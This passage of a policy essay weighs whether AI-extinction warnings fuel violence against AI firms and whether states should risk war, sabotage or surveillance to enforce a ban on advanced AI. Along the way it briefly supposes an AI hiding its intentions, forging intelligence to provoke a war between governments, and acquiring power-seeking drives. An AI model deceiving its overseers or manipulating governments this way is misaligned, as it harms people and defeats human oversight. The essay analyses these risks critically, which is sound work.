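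The comparison with the river assumes that the poison is real. If step 1 is false, the warnings frighten people for nothing, and no benefit offsets any violence they contribute to. The two sides may find each other's position so outrageous because each judges the warnings by its own estimate of the danger. Nobody can know in advance which estimate is right, so it is fairer to ask whether a speaker had good reasons for the warning and stated it accurately. By that standard, it is acceptable to report a well-founded estimate of 10% as 10%, but not to tell a frightened audience that doom is certain and a few months away without good reason to think so, even if the speaker also condemns violence.

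Blaming named people and saying that the danger calls for violence both seem more dangerous than estimating the risk. "This man is going to kill your children" gives a reader a target, which "AI may kill everyone" does not. Yudkowsky's argument that AI companies would replace anyone who left gives a reader less reason to blame an individual. The taunts that Mowshowitz collected do the second, because in them opponents told believers to attack the laboratories if they were sincere. The taunters supply steps 4 to 6 to people who have accepted only steps 1 to 3, and by Weiss-Blatt's own standard they are more to blame than Elmore.

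In his response to the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics. Aguirre said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. These statements largely agree, and a campaigner could follow both and still publish a high estimate of the risk.

### What research on lone attackers suggests

Researchers have long found that radical beliefs predict violence poorly, because nearly everyone who holds them stays peaceful. Belief in extinction can therefore be one cause of an attack, but it is far from enough on its own. Other factors must explain why one person acts when thousands who share the belief do not.

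Mental illness is sometimes part of the explanation. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, examined 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorism alone or with little help. About a third had a history of mental illness. A diagnosis does not make a person's stated cause irrelevant, and most of the 119 had strong beliefs and no known diagnosis.

The same study found that in nearly two-thirds of the cases, the attacker had told family or friends about his intentions. Moderated public forums run by groups like PauseAI can therefore give other people a chance to notice when someone is drifting towards violence. Shutting the forums down would push the conversation somewhere with no moderators. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks that nonviolent organising has become more important since the attack because it gives people "something other than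 violence to do". Her view is plausible, although nobody has measured whether the group steers more people away from violence than towards it.

PauseAI expelled the members who wanted to break the law, and they formed their own group. One of them then reportedly wanted to go further still. Each split can leave the more radical people together, with fewer moderate friends to argue with them, so an expulsion that protects a group's reputation may also remove a restraint on the people it expels. Still, PauseAI could hardly have kept these members while forbidding what they wanted to do.

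Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring legitimate concerns can fuel resentment and, at the margins, violence, though he thinks it wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of campaign groups. His example is the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, they first asked for negotiation and regulation, and some began breaking machines only after these efforts had repeatedly failed.

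This theory supports open debate, but it can't be the whole explanation. American opponents of data centres have often succeeded. Between April and June 2025, local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, by The Next Web's count. Yet officials who back data centres have still received death threats.

### Environmentalists and opponents of abortion

Environmentalists have also warned of mass death, for much longer and to far larger audiences. Their violent fringe has mostly attacked property. In the United States, members of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front committed arson and vandalism that caused many millions of dollars of damage, apparently without killing anyone. Other activists put metal spikes in trees to deter loggers, and at least one sawmill worker was badly injured when a blade struck a spike. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people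 between 1978 and 1995, hated industrial technology in general and worked alone. Such acts were rare, but they brought the word "ecoterrorist" into the language.

The campaign against abortion is a less comforting comparison. Its supporters believe that a mass killing is already taking place, and a few of them have killed to stop it. The National Abortion Federation, which represents American clinics, has counted 11 murders, 42 bombings and about 200 arsons since 1977. The murderers are a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of Americans who oppose abortion. Still, some causes have had deadlier outliers than others, so it isn't enough to say that every large cause has violent outliers.

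This fringe may have been so much more lethal than the environmental one partly because a clinic attacker could believe he was saving particular lives that same week, while burning down a ski resort saves nobody in particular. Some activists also told potential attackers that killing was right. After a gunman murdered a doctor in Florida in 1993, Paul Hill, a former minister, circulated a statement calling such killings justified, and around thirty people signed it. The next year Hill killed another doctor and the doctor's escort.

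Fear of AGI, like opposition to abortion, concerns human deaths and holds identifiable people responsible. But attacking one executive would not obviously save anyone, and no prominent figure in the movement against AGI has published anything like Hill's statement. The leaders' disavowals of violence have some value, because they deny potential attackers the approval that Hill's signatories gave. However, the anti-abortion murders continued even though the main anti-abortion organisations condemned them.

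### Other reasons for attacking the AI industry

Many threats against the industry have nothing to do with extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) describes violence against local officials over data centres, which more than 500 local governments have restricted. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the vandalism of an AI laboratory.

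| When | Incident | Reported motive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Alleged threat to kill people at OpenAI's offices | Probably extinction, since the suspect had co-founded Stop AI | Goldman |
| April 2026 | Shooting aimed at an Indianapolis politician | Apparently his support for a data centre | Dee |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home | Extinction, according to the complaint | Rodriguez and colleagues |
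| 12 April 2026 | Shots fired at or near Altman's home | Unknown; prosecutors had no evidence of a link to the firebomb | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | Online threat against the children of Anthropic employees | Personal grievance over an alleged theft | Ellis and colleagues |
| By August 2026 | Death threats against a township treasurer in Michigan, who resigned | A planned data centre | Gizchina |
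| September 2026 | Protesters ransack an AI laboratory | Unclear | Wilkins |

Only two of the seven incidents have a reported link to fear of extinction, and one of those was a threat. The list is far from complete, so it can't be used to estimate how common that link is. But it does show that much of the anger would remain if nobody warned of extinction. People also fear losing their jobs, paying more for electricity, or being constantly monitored by their employers. Dee argues that for many young Americans, a future in which everyone lives but their work is worthless and nobody explains why is worse than one in which "everyone dies". Blaming all seven incidents on "doomers" is a mistake, just as it would be to blame environmentalists for every death threat over a data centre.

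Even the incidents with a clear motive are too few to give a reliable rate. If the firebomb is the only attack that fear of extinction has caused since the warnings became prominent in spring 2023, and such attacks occur at random at a steady rate, then one attack in about 3.7 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in 150 years and three every two years. The estimate would change a great deal if the September vandals also turned out to be afraid of extinction. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because threats were rising in 2026 along with AI's abilities, the number of data centres and the volume of warnings, and there are too few cases to separate their effects.

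One attack also doesn't show that people who fear extinction are unusually violent. Americans commit roughly 40 or 50 murders per million people in an ordinary year. If a million Americans take the danger seriously, one attempted murder connected with that belief adds little to the violence expected from a group that size, and perhaps nothing if the person would otherwise have attacked someone else. If a court finds that the prosecutors have the facts right, the case can show that warnings can lead to violence. Psychiatric evidence at a trial might reveal whether the warnings gave the attacker a reason to kill or only affected the choice of victim.

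## Should states risk war to enforce a ban?

Unlike a lone attacker, an alliance of governments can credibly promise to leave alone every country that complies with a ban. If a country refuses and the alliance does nothing, the ban binds only those who were willing to obey it anyway. If the alliance attacks, it may start a war. Step 5, applied to war, is the claim that running this risk would make extinction less likely overall.

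### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in March 2023 in response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, which he thought was far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for tracking every AI chip sold.

Two passages caused most of the controversy. In the first, he wrote that if intelligence agencies believed a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he asked diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than "preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would "run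 some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

So he proposed conventional strikes on data centres, and accepted that the country attacked might respond with nuclear weapons. He did not propose using nuclear weapons first. The target in his example had never signed the treaty, so his proposal went beyond members policing one another.

Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on LessWrong argued over whether it called for violence. One compared the threat to a robber's "Your money or your life". Another answered that it no more called for violence than the treaties against chemical weapons do. A third pointed out that countries have seldom used force over breaches of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that doing so was of doubtful legality, and that nobody had seriously suggested risking nuclear war over a breach.

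The third reader seems right to measure the proposal against how states behave. A published threat of this kind resembles lawful force in two ways, since a country could foresee the strike and could avoid it by not building. However, the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto that permission, so the Council could never authorise a strike on any of them. Without that permission, the alliance would have to argue that a data centre on another continent was an attack on its members, which is a very broad reading of self-defence.

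### How the press reported it

The article reached a White House press briefing, and some of the coverage was wrong. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* told readers that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI, but the passages it quoted don't call for that. Its headline was more accurate, because he did rank nuclear war as the lesser disaster. Futurism quoted the airstrike line accurately but described his aim as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used.

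In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that opponents also invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. The claim about nuking is false. "Bombing" fairly describes an airstrike, but it leaves out the governments, the agreement and the condition, which makes a foreign policy proposal sound like advice to an individual.

A reply he wrote on Twitter a few days after the article did him more harm. According to the Taipei Times (2023), when someone asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough had to survive to form "a viable reproductive population", since humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the message because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike.

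In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Émile Torres calculates that Yudkowsky's answer allows 8,053,960,000 deaths if 40,000 people are enough to keep the species going. Torres once believed in longtermism (the view that we owe future people as much as those alive now) and is now one of its fiercest critics. Torres concedes that Yudkowsky supports only conventional first strikes, but asks what difference this makes if a nuclear war follows.

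The clarification about first strikes covers who would fire first, but not whether so many deaths are an acceptable way to stop AGI. If AGI were certain to kill everyone and a war were certain to stop it, a war with 40,000 survivors would be the less terrible outcome, and saying so would be a grim comparison rather than a policy. But the question was how many deaths are acceptable, and the answer gave a limit without reference to how likely AGI was to kill everyone or how likely the war was to prevent it. This reasoning is very close to step 4.

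### How a threat is supposed to make the strike unnecessary

Yudkowsky restated the proposal more carefully in April 2026. He imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data centre that nobody can inspect. In his view, diplomats should tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. They would strike only if diplomacy failed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its government would not survive the retaliation, but he would accept that risk. He calls the taboo on using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs of the years since 1945, and says his plan does not require anyone to break it.

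The aim is for the threat to be so clear that nobody ever tests it. Suppose an illegal data centre is worth 100 to a government if the alliance leaves it standing, and costs the government 50 if the alliance destroys it. Building pays unless the government puts the chance of a strike above

*100 / (100 + 50)*,

or about 67%. A government that expected superintelligence to make it master of the world might value the data centre at 1,000 instead, and would then build unless it thought a strike at least 95% likely. (All these numbers are invented.) Few threats are that believable. Persuading the government that AGI would kill its own people works on the other side of the sum, by lowering what it hopes to gain, and needs no missiles.

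Yudkowsky cites two wars to argue for plain speaking. On one historical view, Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself in 1939, mistook the diplomatic courtesies for weakness, and invaded. Saddam Hussein seems to have made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. These cases show that vague threats are dangerous. But Britain's prime minister had announced the guarantee to Poland in Parliament months before the invasion. Hitler had also watched Britain give way over Czechoslovakia in 1938, so he had reason to doubt that it would fight, however clearly it worded its warnings.

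A nuclear-armed violator has the best reason for such doubts. If China told the United States to close OpenAI within six months or lose its data centres to airstrikes, the American government would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite further demands. It would probably also move its AI work somewhere harder to hit. Vice makes the same objection to Yudkowsky's article, saying that an airstrike by either country on the other "would start a war, full stop".

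His plan partly avoids this because the United States and China would both belong to the agreement and would be threatening others. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why critics assumed that China's leaders would never see the danger, since "They aren't suicidal." That is a reasonable hope, but the threat depends on both powers agreeing, and it can't make them agree. If either stays out or cheats, nobody is strong enough to make it stop without unacceptable losses.

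The odds are better against smaller countries. Another reader on the same forum expected most of them to give way once the great powers had agreed, and sanctions to come before any strike. Since so few firms can make advanced chips, the alliance could also cut off a violator's supply. A third reader cited Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and of a suspected Syrian one in 2007 as precedents for a strike that did not lead to war. However, neither country had nuclear weapons, and after 1981 Iraq started a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium. Some historians have therefore concluded that the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely.

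Threatening war to enforce a ban also raises a fairness problem, even if the threat works as a deterrent. A poor country that had never signed the agreement would face the same threat for training a large model to look for medicines as another country would for trying to build a superintelligence.

### When the intelligence is wrong

A state that strikes to enforce a ban has to rely on intelligence to choose its target, and intelligence is sometimes wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

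Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose there are 200 large data centres in the world and 2 of them are illegal. Analysts correctly flag an illegal one 90% of the time, and wrongly flag a legal one 5% of the time. On average they will flag 1.8 illegal centres and 9.9 legal ones, so a flagged centre has about a 15% chance of being illegal. If an alliance bombed centres on this evidence, most of its targets would be legal.

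Inspectors could lower the error rate, which is a strong reason to have them in place before anyone makes threats. But a country with something to hide will keep them out, and so may one that only wants to protect its military secrets. Iraq often blocked inspectors before 2003. A hostile AI, if one existed, could also forge evidence, and it might benefit from a war between the governments trying to contain it.

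### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) propose a different use of force. They dismiss a voluntary halt as an aspiration, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. That is a good argument against a pause that relies on trust, but it is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for inspections and, as a last resort, attacks.

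"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. Everyone may die if the rival loses control of it, and the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. The government therefore has good reason to sabotage the project in either case, and because every government can work this out, all of them should be deterred from rushing ahead. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other.

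The means escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Their model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment without starting a war. They describe MAIM as the situation states are already in, rather than something to negotiate. But they also advise governments to get better at sabotaging AI projects, so they are recommending a policy as well as predicting one.

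Under the proposal, governments would try to keep sabotage from growing into war by stating in advance how they would respond to each provocation and by building large data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services. The standoff is supposed to last only until better checks make it safe to go further.

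*Superintelligence Strategy* thus reverses Yudkowsky's order. He wants an agreement first, with force behind it, while MAIM begins with the threat and hopes that inspections will follow because they are less unpleasant than sabotage. This has the practical advantage that nobody has to ratify anything. It also means that no common rule says what is forbidden. By their account, a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival thinks the risk unacceptable. Suppose five rivals each have a 5% chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake that year is

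*1 − 0.95⁵*,

or about 23%. A council that has to agree before acting would make far fewer mistakes of this kind, although it would also miss more real violations.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) shares the goal of avoiding a race but doubts that MAIM would stay stable. AI companies may learn to protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs, especially once they can use large numbers of AIs to find and fix weaknesses. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes. In one scenario, a government wrongly believes that a rival is training the most advanced model yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government fires on the data centre to keep its own threats credible.

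MAIM also deters only governments that believe in it. A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology has no reason to expect an attack, and will see the first act of sabotage as unprovoked aggression. Even among governments that believe in it, sabotage can probably only slow AI, because dangerous projects will need smaller and smaller clusters. A cap on compute weakens over time for the same reason.

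*Against racing to AGI* also raises the possibility that deterrence would make the AIs themselves more dangerous. Governments would want systems that are good at watching and outmanoeuvring a powerful enemy, and training for that could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI risky. This is speculative, and the paper grants that countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. It reaches no verdict on deterrence, because racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, and a slower pace would leave more time for work on alignment.

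### Counting expected deaths

Readers of the TIME article tended to think that a government should risk war over AGI only if the danger passed some threshold. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the risk of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. On LessWrong, another thought nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk were 1% and support them if it were 50%.

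Both readers were looking at the wrong number. What matters is how far a ban *lowers* the risk of extinction, and the size of the risk does not reveal that. In the rule that separated a ban on training runs from a ban on hand axes, *Δp × L > C*, the loss *L* is now the number of people alive, *N*. The cost *C* is the added probability of a war, *w*, times the number of people it would kill, *D*. Counting only deaths, the ban comes out ahead when

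*Δp × N > w × D*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcing the ban adds a 2% chance of a war that kills 2 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. The expected death toll is 40 million. If the ban cuts the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, it saves 410 million expected lives, about ten times as many as the added risk of war is expected to kill. If it cuts the risk by only 0.1 point, it saves 8.2 million, fewer than the war risk is expected to kill. The break-even point is a cut of about half a percentage point.

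| Extinction risk without the ban | Extinction risk with it | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths in war | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 410 million | 40 million | 370 million saved |
| 90% | 89.9% | 8.2 million | 40 million | 31.8 million lost |

An optimist in the first row should support the ban. A pessimist in the second should oppose it if, for example, they think secret projects will build AGI whatever governments do. The total risk matters only because it limits how much risk a ban can remove. Someone who put it at 0.3% would have to reject even a perfect ban, given this risk of war.

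The same calculation gives a different answer once a country has defied the ban. Suppose the 2% came from a 10% chance that some country would defy the ban and a 20% chance that striking it would set off the war. Before anyone defies the ban, the expected toll is 40 million deaths. Once a country has defied it, the expected toll of a strike is 400 million. To justify that, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 4.9 points, roughly ten times the reduction needed to justify the ban as a whole. If there were also only a 15% chance that the target was an illegal data centre, destroying a truly illegal one would have to cut the risk by about 32 points.

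A government can therefore have good reason to make the threat and good reason not to carry it out, and a would-be violator can work this out too. The alliance could try to bind itself in advance, for instance by stationing forces nearby or passing laws that require a response, but this would make a false alarm more dangerous because it would be harder to back down.

The 2% also has to be the amount by which enforcement raises the risk of war, because a world without a ban might also have a war over AI. *Against racing to AGI* describes several ways a race could start one. If AI became good enough at finding hidden missiles and submarines, a country might fear losing its ability to strike back and keep its forces ready to fire at the first ambiguous sign. The loser of the race might also attack before the winner could use its advantage. If an unrestrained race carried a 3% chance of the same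 war and an enforced ban only 2%, the ban would save lives by reducing the risk of war as well as the risk of extinction.

### Future generations and the aftermath of a war

The calculation so far leaves out future generations, who could still exist after a war with billions of survivors but not after extinction. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres uses this difference to explain, with some disgust, how people like Yudkowsky can consider a nuclear war far less bad than an AI catastrophe.

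Counting future people can reverse the result. If humanity's survival would allow another 820 billion people to live, the ban that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 828 million expected lives instead of 8.2 million, far more than the war would kill. If the future population is large enough, this calculation would justify almost any war. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, whom Torres quotes in *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, imagined an American president who learns that somewhere in Germany a man has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If the president counts only people alive today, stopping the man saves 8,200 expected lives, while destroying Germany to do it would kill about 84 million. But if the president expects more than 84 trillion future people, destroying Germany saves more expected lives than it takes. Most people would see that as a reason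 to distrust the calculation.

But counting future people also makes the war look worse. A nuclear war that killed 2 billion people might leave the survivors facing famine and the collapse of trade and medicine. If it had a 5% chance of eventually ending humanity, a 2% chance of the war would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. That would cancel the whole benefit of the weaker ban, however many future people one counted.

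It also isn't obvious that the war would stop AGI. It might destroy chip factories and power stations, and so delay large training runs by years. But surviving governments would keep whatever chips and models they had, and would want any weapon that might help them win. The Second World War did not slow work on the atomic bomb. The United States built one in about three years, partly for fear that Germany would build one first. Nobody could have sent inspectors into Germany during the war to check whether it was trying.

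## Would a lasting ban require mass surveillance?

A ban could also fail if somebody built AGI where no satellite or inspector would find it. Watching everybody would be the surest way to prevent that, and Max Hodak objected at the DealBook panel that a ban would require it. Whether he is right depends on how many people can build AGI and how quickly that number grows.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

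In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one by luck rather than by care.

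Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would rediscover the method. Even in what he calls the optimistic scenario, governments would have to confiscate glass, raid homes and pay informants.

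Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have many different motives. A few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

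He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive few. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200. If each of them tried once, police would need to keep the chance of missing each one to about 0.0013% to have a 90% chance of stopping them all, and no police force comes close to that today.

Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might be able to enforce a lasting ban. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send video and audio to the cloud. AI programs would look for suspicious activity and alert an officer, who could speak to the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

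He does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If the hypothesis is true, he counts that as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against objections that his paper mostly leaves aside. He also acknowledges that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which whoever took power next could use.

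Bostrom proposes the neck tag for weapons that any individual could use. He has a separate category for technologies that give a few powerful states an incentive to act destructively, and he suggests that a race to superintelligence could belong there. Watching citizens does little about that danger, but an arrangement that states themselves obey would help. So while only large companies and governments can build AGI, his argument supports something like a treaty. It would support the neck tag only if AGI became cheap. Cheap AGI would be even harder to police than his easy bomb, because someone could build it out of greed or curiosity, without wanting destruction.

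### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the parody about hand axes, made a serious argument later that year in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal limits with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

He thinks a pause meant to be short could easily become one of these. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. An AI pause that ended only when companies proved their systems safe might last for decades, since nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. The longer the pause lasted, the more computing power developers would have when it ended, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. Governments might extend the pause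 to avoid this, which would make the eventual jump larger.

Barnett argues that sustaining such a pause would probably require a single world government, because any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. Countries that refused to join might have to be forced in by war. He points out that governments haven't even eliminated tax havens, where countries gain much less by refusing to cooperate.

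The comparison with tax havens is imperfect because a country can become a tax haven by passing a law, while training a large AI model requires chips that only a few companies can make. A country that hosted AGI development would also risk killing its own citizens, a risk that tax havens don't face.

His argument for a police state is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every government cooperated. He thinks about 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, based on one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. In 2023 that much computing cost roughly $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made hardware ten times more expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and he thinks they come mostly from small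 experiments and papers posted online. Stopping that research would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

Barnett says that his conclusion is uncertain and that supporters of a pause don't necessarily want a police state. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that observation less comforting, though they don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

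### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so each year they can reach a given level of ability with less compute. If a system needs 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*10²⁶ / rᵗ*.

If the computation needed to train a given system falls by a factor of three each year, a system that takes about 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten years, or about 59,000 times fewer. An H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that speed, training the system today would occupy some 29,000 chips for 100 days, but in ten years a single chip could do it in 49 days. Inspectors who can find a building with 29,000 chips would need a great deal of help to find one chip in a spare room.

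Threefold a year is near the low end of recent estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites twofold to sixfold, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds a median of around 10, but its results run from 2 to 400 and it describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the figure in its title. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, probably gives the best single guess. It surveys most of the other estimates, tries to include the later stages of training, and settles on tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

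At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a rate of 2.1 for 2012 to 2023. The table shows how long a system that needs 10²⁶ operations to train would stay above MIRI's proposed cap, and how long it would take before one chip could train it in about 50 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Drops below 10²⁴ operations after | One chip is enough after |
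|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years | 14.8 years |
| 3 times | Worked example | 4.2 years | 10 years |
| 3.5 times | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.7 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2 years | 4.8 years |
| 60 times | MIRI | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |

If Epoch AI's guess is right, a ban that monitored only large data centres would struggle to work within five years. But the same guess shows why extending these trends very far is unreliable. After ten years at that rate, the system would need only 10¹⁶ operations, and one chip could train it in 25 seconds. Even the threefold rate ends up about 600 times below Barnett's estimate for the brain, the only general intelligence anyone has seen. Barnett replies that evolution did not select for brains that take little computation to produce. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how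 much less computation a mind could need.

### Would a ban on research slow the fall?

Barnett assumes that small experiments drive the progress. The best evidence against this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who removed recent improvements from a small language model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, and adding estimates from the literature for other improvements kept the total below 100. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

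They argue that much of the difference comes from methods that bring large gains only in large training runs. The most important is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, its advantage over the older design grew with compute. They estimate that in runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35 times a year, which is less than the gain from better hardware. If that rate also held for illegal small runs, a ban would have about 37 years before one chip was enough.

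This helps a ban in two ways. Someone breaking the ban with a few chips would miss the largest gains, and researchers without big computers would struggle to discover new ones, since many ideas that work in small tests fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal limits, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

But their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and they had to extrapolate to runs thousands of times larger. They also left out much of the recent work on reasoning. Epoch AI observes that AI improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than larger runs do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long limit on compute might itself lead researchers to develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs.

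Part of the measured progress would not help anyone build the first AGI. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. One early example kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Copying an ability this way takes much less compute, but it requires a model that already has the ability, and no such model would exist for AGI if a ban came before anyone had trained one.

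If governments banned the research as well, they would have to watch researchers. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), this is easier because testing ideas takes compute and few people can advance the field, but AI will probably take over much of the research, which would make it harder. The interviews in MIRI's draft treaty would be a real loss of freedom for these specialists. They would still be far from mass surveillance, and closer to what the millions of Americans with security clearances already accept, though those Americans chose their jobs knowing the terms.

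Automated research could undo all this, because officials cannot interview software running on a hidden computer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that improve their successors while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because the available data are too poor to estimate one. If a ban left such systems in use, the compute requirement might therefore fall faster than before.

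### Watching chips instead of people

The main reason to think a ban could work without making people wear cameras around their necks is that few factories can make advanced AI chips. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI (2026; not Matthew Barnett), describes how governments could use this. They would keep chipmaking machines in a few countries, require new chips to report their location to work, and have small customers rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. Officials would then know where the chips are without needing to monitor conversations in people's homes.

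He acknowledges that this could stop working. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, and countries may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Researchers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites. He thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Hundreds of millions of people own such cards, so a government that still wanted to enforce the ban would need something close to the mass surveillance Bostrom describes.

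A ban would also need more surveillance if somebody trained a dangerous model and it leaked. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The surveillance needed therefore depends heavily on when the ban starts, which is why MIRI wants to act before such a model exists.

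Small developers may also eventually catch up with large ones. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. On some measures without a ceiling, the developer that spends more keeps its lead. A ban has to account for small developers reaching a fixed level of danger, which they can do without ever catching up.

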